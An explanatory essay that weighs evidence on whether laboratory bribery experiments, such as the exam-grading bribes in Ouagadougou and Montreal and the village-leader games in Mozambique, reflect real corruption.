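In *Can Corruption Be Studied in the Lab?*, Armantier and Boly (2008) give four reasons why people might behave differently in a laboratory than in real bribery. Participants play with money the researcher has just given them, and nobody goes to prison or gets hurt. They usually play a short, anonymous game, whereas a real payer and official may deal with each other for years. A random draw decides who plays the official, but some real officials may have chosen their jobs for the bribes. Participants also know that a researcher is watching, which may make them behave better than they would in private.

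Participants don't risk prison, which should make bribery more common in the laboratory than outside it, but they know a researcher is watching, which should make it rarer. So nobody can tell in advance whether experiments overstate or understate bribery.

Dušek, Ortmann and Lízal raised similar doubts in 2004, when there were only a handful of corruption experiments. They asked whether the participants resembled the people whose behaviour researchers wanted to explain, and whether the task resembled the real one. Almost every experiment used students, and most never mentioned bribery. The games also lasted for one round or a fixed number of rounds, whereas relationships in daily life rarely have a fixed end. Participants may have brought habits from those relationships into games where the habits made less sense, which would explain some of the trust between payers and officials in Bonn.

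Small stakes worried them less, because a researcher can always offer more money. They describe an experiment by Frank and Schulze that had larger stakes and a real victim. Members of a German student film club imagined that they were its manager and chose a firm to do a job for it. The honest choice cost the club DM20 and earned the manager nothing, while the most corrupt one cost DM200 and earned a bribe of DM144 (about €74). Frank and Schulze carried out one member's choice, drawn at random. Only 9.4% made the honest choice when there was no risk of punishment. Researchers still can't threaten participants with prison, however much money they offer.

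### The same bribe in a laboratory and a real job

Armantier and Boly tested whether people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. In Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, a recruitment firm advertised a half-day job marking exam papers, and 166 people did it without knowing it was part of a study. Each sat alone in a room with 20 dictation papers. The eleventh had a banknote attached, with a message asking the grader to find few mistakes. In Montreal, 125 people marked the same papers in a laboratory, knowing they were in an experiment.

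The eleventh paper contained 20 mistakes, and graders were supposed to fail any paper with more than 15. The bribe was a fifth of the grader's pay in both cities. In Ouagadougou, the grader's pay was about a sixth of the monthly minimum wage. In other versions of the experiment, the researchers raised the pay by 40%, doubled the bribe, or told graders they would re-mark some papers and fine inaccurate grading.

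| Version | Took the bribe, Montreal | Took the bribe, Ouagadougou | Took it and passed the paper, Montreal | Took it and passed the paper, Ouagadougou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | 67% | 48% | 27% | 24% |
| **Higher pay** | 48% | 37% | 29% | 28% |
| **Larger bribe** | 66% | 69% | 25% | 44% |
| **Accuracy checks** | 66% | 41% | 22% | 11% |

Graders in Montreal faced no penalty for taking the standard bribe and didn't have to do anything in return. A selfish grader would always have taken it, but a third of the graders refused. In Ouagadougou about half refused, though some of them may have feared getting caught.

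In the standard version, 60% of the graders who accepted the bribe in Montreal failed the paper anyway, as did 50% in Ouagadougou. The risk that an official will keep a bribe and do nothing therefore also exists outside laboratory games.

After adjusting for graders' age, religiousness and other characteristics, Armantier and Boly found that higher pay made graders less likely to take the bribe, and that the effect did not differ significantly between the cities. But the better-paid graders who did take it were more likely to pass the paper, so the share who did both hardly changed in either city. Similarly, in Van Veldhuizen's experiment in Amsterdam, higher pay reduced bribe-taking more clearly than it reduced favours.

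The lack of a significant difference between the cities is only weak evidence that higher pay had the same effect in each. Each version had only 30 to 45 graders per city, so the effect could have differed by as much as 30 percentage points without being detectable in the raw figures.

Doubling the bribe made no difference in the Montreal laboratory but raised acceptance in a real job in Ouagadougou from 48% to 69%. Because both the country and the setting differed, this comparison can't show which one mattered. Armantier and Boly (2013), in *Comparing Corruption in the Laboratory and in the Field in Burkina Faso*, therefore added a laboratory in Ouagadougou. Boly (2012), in *On the External Validity of Corruption Lab Experiments*, reports that the level of corruption there was virtually identical to that in the real job in all four versions of the experiment. The larger bribe's effect seems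 to have depended on the city rather than on whether people knew they were in an experiment.

This is good evidence that a researcher's attention makes little difference to who takes a bribe, at least in a task like this one. But unlike career officials, the graders had no long-term job to lose and never met the person bribing them. The experiment also can't show how payers behave, because the researchers controlled the offers.

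### Do students bring their countries with them?

If students who grew up around corruption bribe more in a game, the game probably measures something that exists outside it. Barr and Serra could test this at Oxford in *Culture and Corruption* because their participants came from 43 countries, including some of the most and least corrupt in the world.

In *Corruption and culture* (2010), Barr and Serra report that the level of corruption in undergraduates' home countries predicted who would act corruptly, but it did not predict how graduate students played. They repeated the experiment in 2007 with the same result. They also found that students who had spent longer in the UK were less likely to bribe, but this didn't explain the difference between graduates and undergraduates. Perhaps people who leave a corrupt country for graduate study are unusual, though undergraduates who study abroad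 are hardly typical either.

Comparisons between students in different countries are less encouraging. In 2009, Lisa Cameron and colleagues published the results of a bribery game, played in Australia, India, Indonesia and Singapore, that let players punish corruption. Students' willingness to punish varied more between countries than their willingness to bribe. According to Boly, Indian students were the most likely to behave corruptly and Australian students the least, as the countries' reputations would suggest. But students in Singapore, which has one of the world's cleanest governments, tolerated corruption more than students in Indonesia.

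Singapore may have little corruption because it pays officials well and enforces the law strictly, not because its people have unusual scruples. A laboratory game replaces a country's institutions with the researcher's rules, so it could miss what keeps Singaporean officials honest. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but if we accept it as the reason Singapore's results don't match its reputation, we can't treat the Indian and Australian results as strong evidence for the game just because they do match.

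Officials may also play differently from students. Boly describes an experiment by Alatas and colleagues in which Indonesian public servants were significantly less likely than Indonesian students to engage in corruption. The researchers attribute this to the groups' different life experiences. The public servants may also have had more reason to look honest in front of a researcher.

### From the game to the job

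A stricter test is whether people who behave dishonestly in an experiment are also dishonest at work. Hanna and Wang (2017), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, tried this in India with a task in which participants rolled a die in private and reported the results.

In Bangalore, 669 students about to graduate each rolled a die 42 times and earned more for reporting higher numbers, according to the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Dishonest students prefer government careers*. Honest totals average 147 and exceed about 173 less than 1% of the time, but 34% of the students reported totals that high. Those who cheated were more likely to want a government job.

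The researchers gave the same task to 165 nurses, this time with sweets as the reward. According to Howgego, writing for the news site SciDev.Net, they used fake sick leave to measure corruption among state-employed nurses. Cheating with the die predicted fake sick leave, so a task can reveal something about conduct at work even when the stakes are trivial.

Rolling a die involves no second player, so it is not a bribery game. Hanna and Wang also measured cheating more explicitly with two-player games, but the results did not reliably predict which students wanted a government job. They caution that explicit measures may have little predictive power. Students may find it easier to guess what such a game is testing and adjust their behaviour.

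A bribery game did predict real misconduct in northern Mozambique. In *Measuring corruption in the field using behavioral games*, Armand, Coutts and colleagues (2021) had 206 village leaders each play with ten citizens from their own community. Each citizen received 100 meticais, about two thirds of a day's income, and divided it between a payment to the leader and a private investment. The leader kept all the payments and chose one citizen without knowing who had paid what. That citizen received 300 meticais, but the leader took their investment.

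The leader's dominant strategy was to choose the citizen with the largest investment, because the leader kept the payments regardless of the choice. Citizens who expected this should have paid nothing. But 91% of citizens paid something, and 39% of leaders passed over the citizens who had paid least. Leaders earned an average of 496 meticais, about five times the predicted amount. Armand and colleagues suggest that the leaders may have played as they would in real life, where a leader who rewards bribes can expect more of them.

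To measure real misconduct, the researchers gave each leader 400 meticais to buy refreshments for community meetings and checked what the leader bought. On average, leaders kept 27% of the money. In the game, leaders who kept all of it received 19% larger payments than leaders who kept none, and they tended to choose citizens who had paid more.

This is unusually direct evidence that a bribery game can detect real corruption. But keeping refreshment money is embezzlement, and a leader who does it might still refuse a bribe. Oddly, the leader's conduct predicted payments only from citizens who did not know the leader personally. If citizens were responding to what they knew about a leader, the link should have been stronger among those who knew the leader well.

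### Bribing and perceiving corruption

Comparisons of corruption between countries usually rely on how corrupt people believe each country is. In *Corruption Perceptions and Revealed Behavior*, Pancotto and D'Ecclesiis (2026) tested whether such beliefs match people's own behaviour. Their 396 participants were students in Venice, divided into 99 fixed groups of three citizens and one judge.

The game lasted 12 to 15 rounds. In each round, citizens chose how many of 20 points to put in a common pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided among all four players. Each citizen could then offer the judge up to 5 more points. The judge saw every contribution and offer, decided which bribes to accept, and could spend 1 point to take 3 from a citizen.

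Participants later rated how widespread corruption was in their country on a scale from 1 to 4. The table shows the average ratings, grouped by how much participants offered as citizens or accepted as judges.

| Amount of bribery | Citizens' answer | Judges' answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Lowest third** | 2.78 | 2.61 |
| **Middle third** | 2.86 | 2.73 |
| **Highest third** | 2.77 | 2.88 |

Citizens' answers were not clearly related to what they offered, contributed or lost to punishment. Judges who accepted more bribes and imposed more punishment tended to think corruption was more widespread. The difference between the roles was statistically significant, though the evidence was stronger for punishment than for bribes. Pancotto and D'Ecclesiis note that judges saw more of what happened and had more control over it.

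The researchers asked the question after the game, so they can't tell whether judges' beliefs influenced their decisions or the reverse. They also designed the experiment for another purpose and did not register these hypotheses in advance, which makes a chance finding more likely. The finding of no link among the 295 citizens whose behaviour they could analyse seems more secure than the finding of a link among the 99 judges.

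It fits some of the survey evidence too. Pancotto and D'Ecclesiis cite a Russian survey in which the correlation between people's general view of corruption and their own reported experience of bribery was only 0.09. Studies in other places have found stronger links.

None of this contradicts the evidence that people bribe more when they expect others to. The participants in those experiments answered questions about the other players or a specific kind of bribe, whereas the Venice students gave their opinion of a whole country. But if researchers check a laboratory game against a corruption index and the two disagree, the index could be the one that is wrong.

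### Direction and size

The share of people who bribe is the result least likely to carry over to real life, because it depends on payoffs and rules the researcher chose. It is therefore not an estimate of how many real officials are honest. It varies widely even between experiments. Only 9.4% of the film club members were honest when there was no risk of punishment, and Armantier and Boly cite a refusal rate of 13% in an early version of Cameron's study, compared with 33% in their own laboratory.

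The direction of an effect is more likely to carry over to real bribery. Armantier and Boly (2012), in *On the External Validity of Laboratory Experiments on Corruption*, compared experiments with different amounts of real-world context and found that each type tended to produce similar effects. They regard this as only preliminary support for laboratory results.

The direction of an effect can still depend on where the experiment is run. Boly describes an experiment by Banuri and colleagues in which the threat of punishment by the victim made Americans less likely to engage in corruption. In Pakistan, the threat hardly changed how many people started a corrupt deal, though officials became less likely to return the favour. Banuri and Eckel (2012), in *Experiments in Culture and Corruption*, suggest that societies' different responses to punishment may explain some of the conflicting results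 in this field.

The result can also depend on what the researcher counts. In the film club experiment, a risk of losing all their earnings reduced the share of members who chose the largest bribe from 28.8% to 12.6%, but it also reduced the share who chose honestly from 9.4% to 0.9%. Frank and Schulze attributed the drop in honesty to the threat of punishment, which they argued weakened people's own motivation to be honest.

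A policy brief from PEGNet (2017), a network of development researchers, argues that a laboratory experiment is useful as long as the direction of its result holds elsewhere. That is enough for choosing which policies to test next, but a government deciding whether to pay for a policy also needs to know the size of the effect. Dušek, Ortmann and Lízal discuss an experiment with Ethiopian nursing students in which tripling an official's wage reduced embezzlement by only 30%. If a clinic paid a nurse 100 a month and lost 50 a month to theft, tripling the wage with the same effect would cost an extra 200 a month and save 15.
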